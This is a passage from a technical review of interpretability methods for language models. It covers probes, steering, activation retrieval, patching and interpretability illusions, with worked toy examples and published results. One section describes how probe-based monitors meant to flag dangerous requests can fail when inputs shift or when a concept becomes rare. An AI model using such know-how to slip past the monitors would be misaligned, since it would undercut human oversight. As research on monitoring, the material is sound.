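*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), a preprint from September, follows both kinds of evidence through training. It studies Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved at many points in training. It covers six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points between training steps 1,000 and 143,000. The tasks were four families of controlled contrasts between possible answers. For example, some tasks added distracting cues, and others set the right answer against one the model would normally prefer.

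For every model and checkpoint, Xun measured how well a linear probe could read the right answer from an activation and how well the model's own output distinguished it. Xun then added the probe's direction to the activation and measured how much the right answer gained on its closest rival. Xun compared this effect with the effects of random directions of the same length, using a z-score. This is the effect of the probe's direction minus the average effect of the random ones, divided by the standard deviation of the random effects. Scores between −2 and 2 count as no detectable effect.

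The probe was almost perfect from step 1,000 in every model, with an AUROC of at least 0.990 (the same measure as HARP's AUC). The 12-billion-parameter model's own output then scored 0.524, close to guessing, and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint. Steering had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. It made the right answer less likely in four combinations, all within the first 2,000 steps. It helped in one, the largest model at step 8,000, but the benefit was gone by step 16,000. Xun concludes that readability comes well before any causal effect and that larger models do not close the gap.

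There are several reasons to treat this finding cautiously. The study has a single author, and its repeat on another model family, OLMo-2, covered two sizes and gave a result that counts as weak under the rules Xun fixed in advance. If no direction had any effect, about two of the 48 scores would still fall outside the band by chance, so the five exceptions are weak evidence, although it is suggestive that the four harmful ones all came early. Measurement was also less precise in large models. The largest effect in any model was 0.016, but the noise level was 0.029 in the 6.9-billion-parameter model and 0.033 in the 12-billion one, so the experiment could not have reliably detected an effect of that size in either. The same caution applies to the single positive result.

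A model has learned very little by step 1,000, so a probe that is already near-perfect may be picking up something in the wording of these narrow tasks. If so, Xun's "readable" would mean only that the answer can be recovered from the prompt, which is a much weaker claim than that the model has worked it out.

### Is it the concept or only the direction?

If the null results are right, pushing along the probe's direction had no effect. The concept itself may still have one, because the best direction for reading a concept may not be the direction in which the concept changes the activation.

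Steering along a linear probe's direction can have no effect on the output even when the probe reads a concept perfectly and the model uses that concept. In an invented example, an activation has two numbers, (c + n, n), where c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, and n is something else that varies widely between texts, such as formality. The best linear probe subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels n and leaves exactly c, so its direction is (1, −1). The concept itself moves the activation by (1, 0). If later layers respond only to the sum of the two numbers, c + 2n, the concept affects the output because its presence raises the sum by 1. Steering along (1, −1) raises the first number by 1 and lowers the second by 1, so the sum and the output stay the same.

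Subtracting averages, as HARP does, would have found (1, 0), provided that n had the same average in both groups of texts. Xun used only the trained probe's direction, at one layer, and defends this as the most direct test of whether a direction that is good for reading is also good for writing, which it does test fairly. Stronger pushes did not help in Xun's null cases, and they wouldn't help in the example either.

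In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) asked eight models yes-or-no questions about invented worlds in which, for example, smoking prevents lung cancer. For every model, a linear probe recovered the answer supported by the prompt in at least 96.9% of cases, but the models gave that answer in only 35% to 53%. In Qwen2.5-7B, changing the activation's component along the answer direction moved accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points, whereas replacing the whole activation at a late layer with one from a matching question that agreed with common sense corrected the model's answers to 57% of the 42 questions it had got wrong.

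So something at that layer could change the answer, even though the single direction did not. But the patch copied the whole activation, which so near the end of the network probably includes the "Yes" or "No" that the model was about to give to the other question. The patch therefore shows that the layer affects the answer, but not that the model's representation of cause and effect does. Ding and Zhang also report that deleting the answer direction removed 96% of the difference between the model's predictions for pairs of questions with cause and effect swapped, while deleting a random direction removed none of it. Pushing the same answer direction had no apparent effect, so a researcher who ran only one of the two tests could have concluded either that the direction matters or that it doesn't.

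### Good detectors and good levers

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of detection with steering, and Balasubramanian and Feizi took their ten test concepts from it. It tested 500 concepts at two layers in each of two Gemma models. The table gives average scores for some of the methods, with detection measured by AUROC and steering by the combined score out of 2 described earlier.

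| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

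The top three methods for detection have statistically indistinguishable detection scores, but their steering scores differ more than fivefold. The linear probe detects concepts as well as the difference of averages but steers less than half as well. We would expect this if trained probes rely on activation values that the concept itself doesn't change. For the eight methods that find a direction in activation space, the rank correlation between detection and steering is only 0.29.

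The two SAE rows are the cleanest comparison because they use the same SAEs and differ only in how the researchers picked the feature. Picking the feature that best separated labelled examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. Wu and colleagues also conclude that better classification "does not directly lead to better steering".

However, a low steering score doesn't prove that the model ignores a concept. A direction can bring the concept into the text and still score badly because it damages the rest of the text, as with HARP's directions.

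The word-counting classifier, which uses no activations, scores within 0.03 of the best method. Many of these concepts are plainly visible in the text, so a high detection score, including HARP's, is weak evidence about what the model does internally.

### Heads that cause and heads that generalise

Conversely, a component with a large causal effect may represent the concept poorly. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) looked for attention heads that represent relations between words, such as "is the opposite of". They wrote prompts for seven relations in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice in English. They tested two Llama and two Qwen models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and chose heads in two ways.

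They measured each head's causal effect by patching. A clean prompt might read "Hot → Cold, Big → Small, Clean → ?" and the corrupted one "House → Cold, Eagle → Small, Clean → ?", where the examples no longer share a relation. They put each head's average output from clean prompts into the corrupted run and kept the heads that did most to restore the right answer.

The similarity score compared each head's outputs on every pair of prompts. A head scored highly if its outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a relation, even if their formats differed. This method resembles activation retrieval.

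The two procedures picked different heads. In every model, their top-five lists had no heads in common, and their top-twenty lists shared at most four. Patching from open questions into multiple choice identified the same causal heads again, and not those picked by the other procedure.

Opiełka and colleagues tested what each group of heads carries by adding up the heads' outputs and steering the model with the sum. They gave Llama-3.1-70B a prompt that mixed examples of opposites with examples of translation into French and ended in "salty". Without steering, the model favoured the French word and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%.

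- The vector from the causal heads raised "sweet" by 56 percentage points if it came from open English questions. If it came from French ones, it promoted the beginnings of French opposites. If it came from multiple-choice questions, it raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.
- The vector from the similarity heads raised "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points respectively.

Patching therefore found the heads that make the model perform the task in a given format, but did not separate the relation from the form of the answer, so labelling those heads "opposites" would claim too much. The similarity search found something closer to the relation itself, but missed the heads that contribute most to performing the task. Its vector had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples, so these heads seem able to strengthen a relation that is already present but not to introduce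 one.

Opiełka and colleagues offer two explanations. The similarity heads may detect the relation and pass it to the causal heads, which apply it, or they may be a separate backup. Patching one head at a time would tend to miss a backup, as in the OR circuits described earlier, so the similarity heads' absence from the causal list does not prove that the model never relies on them. The similarity measure favoured heads that distinguish all seven relations, so it could also miss a head that represents only opposites.

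### When a correlate is enough

A defender of retrieval can accept all this and still take the pragmatic position described earlier. An operator who wants a warning when a model represents a request as dangerous needs the warning to be reliable, but doesn't need to know what causes the behaviour. Xun takes this view, arguing that the Pythia results support using probes to detect concepts but not to control behaviour. Ravichander and colleagues likewise accept probes for finding out what information is available to whoever uses the activations next.

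The reply holds as long as the correlate and the thing it stands for occur together in the conditions where the monitor runs. One can check this without any intervention by testing on fresh data from those conditions. The reply fails when the inputs change in a way that separates the two. For example, a probe that recognises verbs because it has learned individual words will do well until people begin to use a familiar noun as a verb. Ding and Zhang's questions separate two things that matter more, the right answer and the answer the model gives. Their probe learned from questions where the evidence agreed with common sense. On questions where the evidence and common sense conflicted, the probe still recovered the right answer, but anyone who used it to predict the model's answer would have been wrong about half the time.

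A monitor can also perform much worse when the concept becomes more or less common. Wu and colleagues added negative examples until only about 1% of the texts contained the concept, which is closer to how often it would appear in ordinary use. Although the model was unchanged, the linear probe's F1 score at one layer of the smaller Gemma model fell from 0.91 to 0.68. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases caught.

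Joshi and colleagues argue that results carry over only once a test has excluded rival explanations, which suggests that it would be safer to monitor a cause of the behaviour than a by-product. Further training could remove a by-product direction without changing the behaviour, and the monitor would then miss it. A direction that the behaviour depends on is harder to remove in that way. But the results on opposites suggest that the heads chosen for similarity would make a better monitor than the causal heads. The causal heads' outputs for the same relation were nearly at right angles in different formats, so a monitor built from their outputs on open questions would probably miss the relation in a multiple-choice test. A monitor supported by causal evidence on one kind of prompt therefore still needs testing on the others.

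The case for relying on correlation is weakest when someone wants to change a model's behaviour and not just monitor it, because deleting a representation that is only a by-product will not stop the behaviour.

### An experiment that would settle it

For a particular concept, the question has an answer that researchers can look for. Take the number of the subject in "The key to the cabinets", where the next word should be "is". Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, use subject–verb agreement as a test because the subject's number should determine the verb and the number of any other noun should not. A convincing experiment would go roughly like this:

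1. Train a probe for the subject's number on sentences where the two nouns vary independently, so that "cabinets" cannot stand in for "key", and compare it with a control task.
2. Change the activation from a singular subject to a plural one. Use several candidate directions, including a difference of averages and one found by distributed alignment search, and not only the probe's own.
3. Train new probes on the edited activations. They should now read a plural subject and find the number of "cabinets" unchanged. Khorasani and colleagues call these two requirements completeness and selectivity (a different sense of the word from Hewitt and Liang's).
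4. Compare the change in the probabilities of "is" and "are" with the effect of random edits of the same size, and with the effect of swapping in the whole activation from "The keys to the cabinets".
5. Repeat with other sentence structures.

New probes are necessary because the old one can give a misleading result. If the subject's number is stored along two directions and the edit changes only one, the old probe may classify the subject as plural while the model still uses the singular value stored along the other direction. *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes a related point in its subtitle, that removing a single direction "is not a necessity test".

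Researchers also need to choose the edit without looking at the verb. Khorasani and colleagues' method computes the change that most raises "are" relative to "is". This controls the output efficiently, but success shows only that editing the activation can make the model produce "are", which is true of almost any late activation.

If editing the subject's number in an activation turns "is" into "are" and random edits don't, the model uses the number at that point. If the edit leaves the verb unchanged, but new probes confirm that the number has changed and swapping the whole activation does change the verb, later layers probably ignore the number there. If swapping the whole activation doesn't change the verb either, the researchers have tested the wrong place, and their null result is not evidence about the concept.

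## Which concepts does a search over single activations miss?

Before researchers can test whether a model uses a concept, they need to know which concept to test and where to look for it. A search of stored activations can help with both, but it cannot find some kinds of concepts. According to Balasubramanian and Feizi, HARP's averages, differences and projections cannot express concepts that a model encodes nonlinearly, conjunctions that no single direction can isolate, or computations that take several steps across layers. The first two limits come more from the linear tools than from retrieval. Relations between items, which their list doesn't mention, are harder for a search to find.

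### Exactly one of two things

Two negations cancel out, so "not possible" and "impossible" mean the same, while "not impossible" means roughly "possible". Suppose a model used one number to record whether a phrase contains "not" and another to record whether it contains "im-", with 1 for present and −1 for absent (an invented example):

| Phrase | Activation | Exactly one negation? |
|---|---|---|
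| not possible | (1, −1) | yes |
| impossible | (−1, 1) | yes |
| not impossible | (1, 1) | no |
| possible | (−1, −1) | no |

The two "yes" activations average (0, 0), and so do the two "no" activations, so subtracting one average from the other, as HARP does, gives the zero vector. A trained linear probe fails too. To score both "yes" phrases as positive, a probe with weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b would need w₁ − w₂ + b and −w₁ + w₂ + b to be positive, so their sum, 2b, would also be positive. Scoring both "no" phrases as negative would require 2b to be negative.

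A nearest-neighbour search works for this concept, although HARP's linear tools do not. The dot product of (1, −1) is 2 with itself, 0 with each of the "no" activations and −2 with (−1, 1), so the closest matches would be other phrases with "not" and without "im-". If someone had labelled the stored activations, a vote among the nearest ones would classify all four phrases correctly.

Without labels, however, a search finds only one corner at a time. A search from "not possible" would not lead to "impossible", or the reverse, because these two phrases are the furthest apart. Someone reading the matches for "not possible" would notice the word "not" but would have no reason to think that the absence of a second negation mattered.

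Many conjunctions are easier to detect than this. To detect phrases with both negations, we can subtract the average of the other three activations, (−1/3, −1/3), from (1, 1). The result points along (1, 1), and "not impossible" scores higher on it than any other phrase. If a model's predictions depend on whether a phrase is negative, it is also useful for some layer to compute this, and the result may get its own direction, which a difference of averages would find.

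### Days of the week in a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for concepts that need more than one direction to represent. They grouped SAE features that point in similar directions and examined the part of each activation that a group accounts for. For some of these groups in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, the days of the week or the months of the year lay in order around a circle.

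One direction cannot tell all the points on a circle apart. If the seven days are evenly spaced, a direction that gives Monday a score of 1 gives both Tuesday and Sunday 0.62. A second direction separates Tuesday from Sunday. HARP can remove several directions at once, so it can handle the circle, and a search starting from "Monday" could return other texts about Monday. But the matches wouldn't show whether the model uses the circle to calculate anything. GPT-2 has the circles, yet it correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions such as which day is two days from Monday, compared with 31 for Mistral 7B and 29 for Llama 3 8B.

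Engels and colleagues therefore intervened in the two more capable models. They moved the activation for the starting day to another day's point on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. In Mistral 7B, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended on the point's angle. So the models take the starting day from its position around the circle.

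In Mistral 7B, adding "very early" or "very late" also shifted a day towards the one before or after it, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) dispute this interpretation in *Spokes, not a Ring*, using experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved an activation around the circle at an early layer, the output barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days. Clock times shifted activations by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" shifted them by a similar amount, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. For weekdays, at least, the model seems to have seven separate states rather than a continuous scale.

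Separate states suit a nearest-neighbour search, but context can obscure them. Gupta and colleagues studied 32,799 excerpts of web text that end in a day of the week. Context shifted the activations so much that the typical spread for a single day was 0.65 in the plane of the circle, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart (both in units of the circle's radius). They then replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one. The spread fell to 0.23, and seven clear clusters appeared. HARP subtracts a single average for its whole database, which doesn't remove these shifts, so a Monday could match a Tuesday from a similar passage.

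### Which fruit is in which box

A search over single activations can miss a relation between two activations, because neither has to contain all of it. One example is the relation between the apple and box A in "The apple is in box A, the pear is in box B". A search could find activations similar to the ones at "apple" and "A", but the matches would probably be about fruit and labelled containers, and they might look much the same if the pear were in box A.

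Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, investigated how models keep such pairs apart. One of their prompts said that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. They proposed that the model gives the two members of a pair matching tags, which they call binding IDs, by adding a vector to each:

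activation at "Alice" = vector for Alice + first person's tag

activation at "France" = vector for France + first country's tag

To answer a question about Bob, the model would then look for the country whose tag matches his.

If activations are sums of this kind, subtracting the average activation of first-named countries from that of second-named countries cancels out the countries and leaves the difference between the two tags. Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference from 500 samples in a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They added it at the first country and subtracted it at the second, which should swap the tags without changing the countries. They did the same for the people. The table shows how often the model still gave the answer that fitted the original text, after a correction for answers it tends to favour.

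| Change to the activations | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same length to both | 97% | 100% |

Swapping one set of tags made the model place Alice in Bangkok, and swapping both sets restored the original pairs. The tags also worked across tasks. In texts with three pairs, tags estimated from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% for tags from the capitals task itself and 31% for random vectors. However, Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task in which the model binds items in another way.

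HARP could have computed these vectors, since they are differences between averages. But its agent would have needed a reason to compare first-named items with second-named ones, and a search is unlikely to provide one. Activations with the same tag may come from texts about countries, shapes or fruit that share only the order in which they name things. A tag also identifies a pair only together with the matching tag elsewhere in the same text.

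### Following a pointer

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced how a model uses such tags to find an answer. In the stories it used, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model has to say what one character believes a container holds. The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 80 examples that the model answered correctly.

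They found a pattern they call a lookback. The model copies a tag to two places. One copy, the address, sits beside information that may be useful later, and the other, the pointer, sits where the model needs that information. An attention head turns the pointer into a query and the address into a key. If the query and key match, the head attends to the address and copies the information stored beside it. In these stories, the model first uses the character and the container to determine whether it needs the first or second drink, then uses that result as a pointer to the drink's name.

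The most striking evidence is a patch that produced an answer wrong for both stories. Suppose the first story mentions beer and then coffee, and the right answer is coffee. In the second story, tea comes first and is the right answer. The researchers took the activation at the last token of the second story's prompt and inserted it into the run on the first. The model answered "beer" when they did this at layers 34 to 52, and "tea" when they did it after layer 56. In the middle layers, then, the activation held a pointer to whichever drink came first, and the model only later used it to fetch the drink's name, which in the first story was "beer".

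Patching one place at a time can miss a lookback. Some stories state that one character can observe the other, which affects what the first character knows. Replacing the activations at that statement in layers 10 to 23 changed the answer, as did replacing the activations at the question and answer tokens after layer 31. Between those ranges, only replacing both sets together changed the answer. Prakash and colleagues explain that changing only the address or only the pointer leaves two tags that do not match.

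These experiments support the role of attention only indirectly, because they patch activations rather than attention patterns. They still count as evidence because only attention heads can carry information from one position to another. Feng and Steinhardt only speculate that certain heads compare binding IDs. A more direct test would transfer only the attention patterns from one run to another, as in the box experiment described earlier.

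Stories with two drinks are also an easy case, because neither drink is in the middle. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks. It reports that models can rely on position for items near the beginning or end of a text, but the positional signal becomes vague in between. The models combine this signal with two other mechanisms that give sharper signals. An explanation based only on order may therefore work for two items but fail for seven.

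### Choosing an option and choosing its letter

A model that answers a multiple-choice question has to choose an option and then produce the letter that stands for it. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) studied when each step happens in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Using school science questions, they trained linear probes to identify the correct option from activations at the tokens between the last option and the answer. The probes succeeded in the middle layers at the line break just after the options, but only in later layers at the tokens nearest the answer.

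When the options are lettered A to D in order, such a probe might be detecting either "first option" or "letter A". Wong and colleagues therefore shuffled the letters, so that the first option might be C, and tested the same probes again. The probes could identify only the correct option's position at the line break, and only its letter near the answer. Wong and colleagues conclude that the models first choose an option by its content and later bind that choice to a letter.

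Patching showed that the early signal may not control the answer. A patch that copied only the part of the activation that the probe reads had a negligible effect at the line break, although the probe could read the right option there. The same kind of patch had a large effect at the opening bracket just before the letter. The models may not use the early signal directly, or the probe may have found directions that work for reading it but not for changing it.

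A second set of patches, which used a probe for whether a single option is correct, was more successful. The probe reads one direction at the line break after that option. The researchers swapped either the letters or the contents of two options and copied the probe's direction between the two versions of the question. When they matched options by letter, the patch restored 87% of the original preference for the right letter in Llama after a letter swap and 75% after a content swap. In Qwen, it restored 45% and 38%. When they matched options by content, the patch restored almost nothing and in one case made the result worse.

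Wong and colleagues take this as a sign that the signal is partly tied to the letter. A simpler explanation is that the direction marks an option as correct. Matching by content copies the correct option's mark to the same option in the other version, where it is still correct, so little should change. Matching by letter puts the mark on an option that is now wrong, and the model tends to choose that option's letter. This explanation also fits Kamath and colleagues' finding that some heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku attend to the option that has a "correct answer" feature. If heads near the answer read these marks directly from the options, patching the choice at the last line break would have little effect.

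A search at the line break and another near the answer might have revealed the same sequence as the probes, but neither search would have shown which of the readable signals affects the answer.

### An unstated sum

The adapter described earlier could read unstated middle steps, such as a film's director, from activations, but that does not show that the model uses them. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) used patching to test for an intermediate step in a different kind of two-step question.

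To answer questions such as which month is six months after August, Llama-3.1-8B seems to treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February. It does not seem to move halfway around the circle of months, although the circle suggests that it might.

Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search and found that both the month and the number to add are available at the last token until layer 18, where the model combines them. They then patched results from one kind of question into another. For example, patching the result of "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". These patches produced the expected answer about as often as the model answers questions about months correctly on its own.

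In the other direction, patching from "six months after August" into an addition problem made the model answer 14 (6 + 8) or 114. Across all such patches, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never gave a month. Two questions with the answer March produced different numbers when their sums were different, such as 3 and 15, which would not have happened if the activation had already held the final month.

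The patches also helped explain some of the model's mistakes. The model cannot correctly say which month is twenty months after October, but patching from that question into an addition problem can make it answer 30, the correct sum. For the questions about months that the model got wrong, 63% of patches revealed the right sum. In those cases, the model had done the addition but failed to convert the sum into a month.

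This is compatible with what Engels and colleagues found. Their interventions showed that similar models take the starting day or month from a circle, but did not show that the models add by moving around it. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circle for the answer appears reliably at the last token only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

A search might do fairly well here. The model represents sums in much the same way for months as for ordinary addition, so a search at layer 18 could return texts about the number 14. A search at a later layer would be more likely to return texts about February. The matches at layer 18 might be confusing, though, because the model represents the sum on several circles at once. On the circle that repeats every ten numbers, 14 is at the same point as 4 and 24. Even clear matches wouldn't show whether the model uses 14 to get February or calculates the month separately.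 Patching showed that changing the sum changes the month.

### Could a broader search find these concepts?

Retrieval might find more concepts than it does in HARP, which searches with one vector from one layer at a time. With databases for several layers, a search might find the sum at one layer and the month at another.

A database could also store pairs of activations, such as those at "apple" and "A". The closest matches would probably still be other pairs of fruits and labels, unless the search compared only the tags. The search could do this by comparing queries with keys, as an attention head does when it follows a pointer. A database of attention outputs could help show what a head copied.

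Opiełka and colleagues' search for attention heads with similar outputs is close to this last kind, but it missed the heads that most affect the answer. Balasubramanian and Feizi leave tools richer than HARP's to future work.

A fair test of a broader search would need to account for text inversion, because a method that reconstructs the sentence about the boxes can read the pairs from it. Testing on sentences with the same words and different pairings would rule out guesses based on the words alone, but not a full reconstruction.

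Patched runs could avoid this problem. Researchers could give each method activations from the run that mixes the two stories about drinks, without the text, and ask what the model will answer. The patched activation comes from a story whose answer is tea, and the others come from a story whose answer is coffee, so nothing would lead a method that only reconstructs the stories to predict "beer". The researchers would have to leave out the later layers, where the model has already fetched the word, and give every method the same layers and positions, so that retrieval doesn't fail just because its database covers too few of them. Month questions that the model answers incorrectly would provide a second test, because a method that reconstructs the question and solves it would predict the right month instead of the model's answer.

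## When do interventions give the wrong answer?

Researchers who use patched runs to test retrieval assume that a patch reveals how the model handles its own activations. This assumption can fail because researchers construct the patched activation, and the model may respond to it in ways that it never responds to text. Interventions can make an unused part of a model look important, or hide the role of a part that the model does use.

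### A patch that creates its own pathway

Suppose every activation in a tiny model has the form (x, 0), and the output depends only on the second number, so x has no effect. A researcher patches along the direction (1, 1)/√2, from a run where x is 1 into a run where x is −1. The two activations score 1/√2 and −1/√2 on this direction, so the patch adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1) to (−1, 0), which gives (0, 1). The output changes because the patch has turned a difference in the first number into a change in the second, which is always 0 in normal use. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the model uses x.

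Patching the activation along a direction from one prompt into another can change the output even when that direction combines two others that would each have no effect if patched alone. Activations along the first, called disconnected, differ between the prompts but cannot affect the output. Activations along the second, called dormant, could affect the output but do not differ between the prompts. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion.

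MLPs have many dimensions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 small, each MLP computes 3,072 numbers and then multiplies them by a matrix to get the 768 that it adds to the residual stream. The matrix therefore maps a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions to zero.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the sentences about Mary and John. They studied the MLP in layer 8, which lies between the heads that pass on the position of the repeated name and the name movers that use it. Wang and colleagues had found, however, that this MLP contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction for the position in the MLP's 3,072 numbers and another in the residual stream just after the layer. They then patched along each direction between sentences with the names in opposite orders. If the logit difference falls by more than 100%, the wrong name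 now has the higher logit on average.

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Wrong name given |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

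Intervening on the direction in the MLP cut the logit difference almost in half, although replacing the MLP's whole activation slightly increased it. Most of the direction's effect vanished when the researchers removed its disconnected part. The direction in the residual stream lost little of its effect when they removed the part that the name movers cannot read. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so such an effect need not reflect anything the MLP has learned.

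### Is it really an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, accept the geometric analysis but object to calling the result an illusion. They point out that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a direction that faithfully represents a concept can also have a large disconnected part. Testing whether the effect survives without that part may therefore lead researchers to reject good explanations.

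Wu, Geiger and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy network from the original paper. The network turns an input x into (x, 0, x), then doubles the second number and adds the third, so it outputs x. The third number carries x to the output. Patching it from a run where x is 5 into a run where x is 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. But when they removed the disconnected part of the third number's direction, patching raised the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the original increase.

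Their result depends on a choice of scale. Removing the disconnected part of the direction (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), whose length is less than 1. If we rescale it to length 1, as patching along a direction normally requires, the output rises to 5. But the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 then passes the test too, because a network with a single output has only one direction that matters. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the faithful one. Either way, the test doesn't pick out the faithful direction, so the objection stands for this network. Makelov and colleagues had noted that the labels are arbitrary here, since rotating the network's middle layer swaps the two directions. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream.

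The disagreement about GPT-2 is partly about how to measure success. Wu, Geiger and colleagues count changed answers and regard 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They add that the logit difference can fall by a large percentage when the probabilities barely change. If the probability of the right name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%, for example, the logit difference falls by about half. But GPT-2 normally gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John", and a 46.7% fall in logit difference would reduce that to between six and seven times, which is a real change even if "Mary" is still the more likely answer. Makelov and colleagues argue that three components with effects of this size would be enough to change the answer.

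Both groups found the position information in the same place. Wu, Geiger and colleagues repeated the search and changed 70% of answers through the residual stream after layer 8, but only 4% through the MLP. The groups still disagree about whether the MLP might contain two signals that normally cancel out, which the patch separates. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but consider it unlikely, because the same reasoning would apply to almost every MLP between two communicating components, and most MLPs seem to play little part in any one task.

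### Editing a fact where it is not stored

Dormant pathways may also explain why editing a fact can succeed in layers where the fact is supposedly not stored. Meng and colleagues used a form of patching called causal tracing to find where a model stores facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They then changed individual facts with ROME, a method that edits the output matrix of one MLP. If causal tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work only there. But Hase and colleagues (2023), whose work Makelov and colleagues describe, found that edits can also work in other layers.

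ROME replaces the matrix W with W + abᵀ, where a and b are vectors. For an activation x, this adds (b · x)a to the MLP's output. The edit therefore reads x along b and writes to the residual stream along a, much like a patch along a single direction. Makelov and colleagues looked for the closest single-direction intervention to each ROME edit in GPT-2 XL and found very similar ones in layers 20 to 35. They scored each intervention by how much it raised the probability of the new answer. After they removed the disconnected part of each direction, every score fell below 0.001.

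An edit can work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that played no part in recalling the fact. Such an edit still achieves its purpose of changing the model, but its success doesn't show that the fact was stored in that layer.

Makelov and colleagues also found patches that replaced one fact with another. Wu, Geiger and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may have learned only to return one particular answer. This objection is weaker against the comparison with ROME, because a ROME edit is supposed to change a single fact.

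### Activations that no text would produce

A patch that activates a dormant direction creates an activation unlike any that the model normally produces. Other interventions can do this too. Suppose the activations for some concept fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). If we take the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. In November 2025, Satchel Grant and colleagues proved in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that patching single numbers between enough pairs of activations produces points outside almost any shape. The exception is a box whose sides line up with the axes.

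Grant and colleagues then examined three methods that researchers use on real models: adding a difference of averages, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstructions, and distributed alignment search. All three produced activations that diverged measurably from natural ones. Their example of the first method was a replication of Feng and Steinhardt's work on binding tags. They stress that divergence does not by itself make such findings wrong.

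Divergence from natural activations is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect later layers. For instance, if later layers respond only to whether a number in the activation is positive, changing that number from 2 to 5 makes no difference, even if 5 never naturally occurs with the rest of the activation. Divergence can be harmful if it activates a part of the network that natural activations leave inactive.

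Grant and colleagues give the example of a network that sorts activations into classes A and B. One of its units computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and is active only if the result is positive.

| Activation | Result | Is the unit active? |
|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | no |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | no |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | −1 | no |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | −2 | no |
| First B plus the difference of averages: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0.5 | yes |

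The average for A minus the average for B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the first B activation makes the network answer "A", but only because of a unit that is never active for a natural A. The result therefore doesn't confirm that the difference captures what the network uses. HARP's steering directions are also differences of averages, so a successful result there could have the same problem.

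The effects of an intervention can also depend on context. In an extended version of this network, the same patch produced the expected answer in some contexts, but in others it made the network choose a third class that it would not normally choose there. Researchers cannot test every context, and they would miss this problem if they tested only contexts where the patch produces the expected answer.

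As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the training of distributed alignment search. If a patch is supposed to produce certain values of the algorithm's variables, there are usually natural activations that already have those values. The penalty pulls the patched activation ĥ towards their average, h*:

penalty = ½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)

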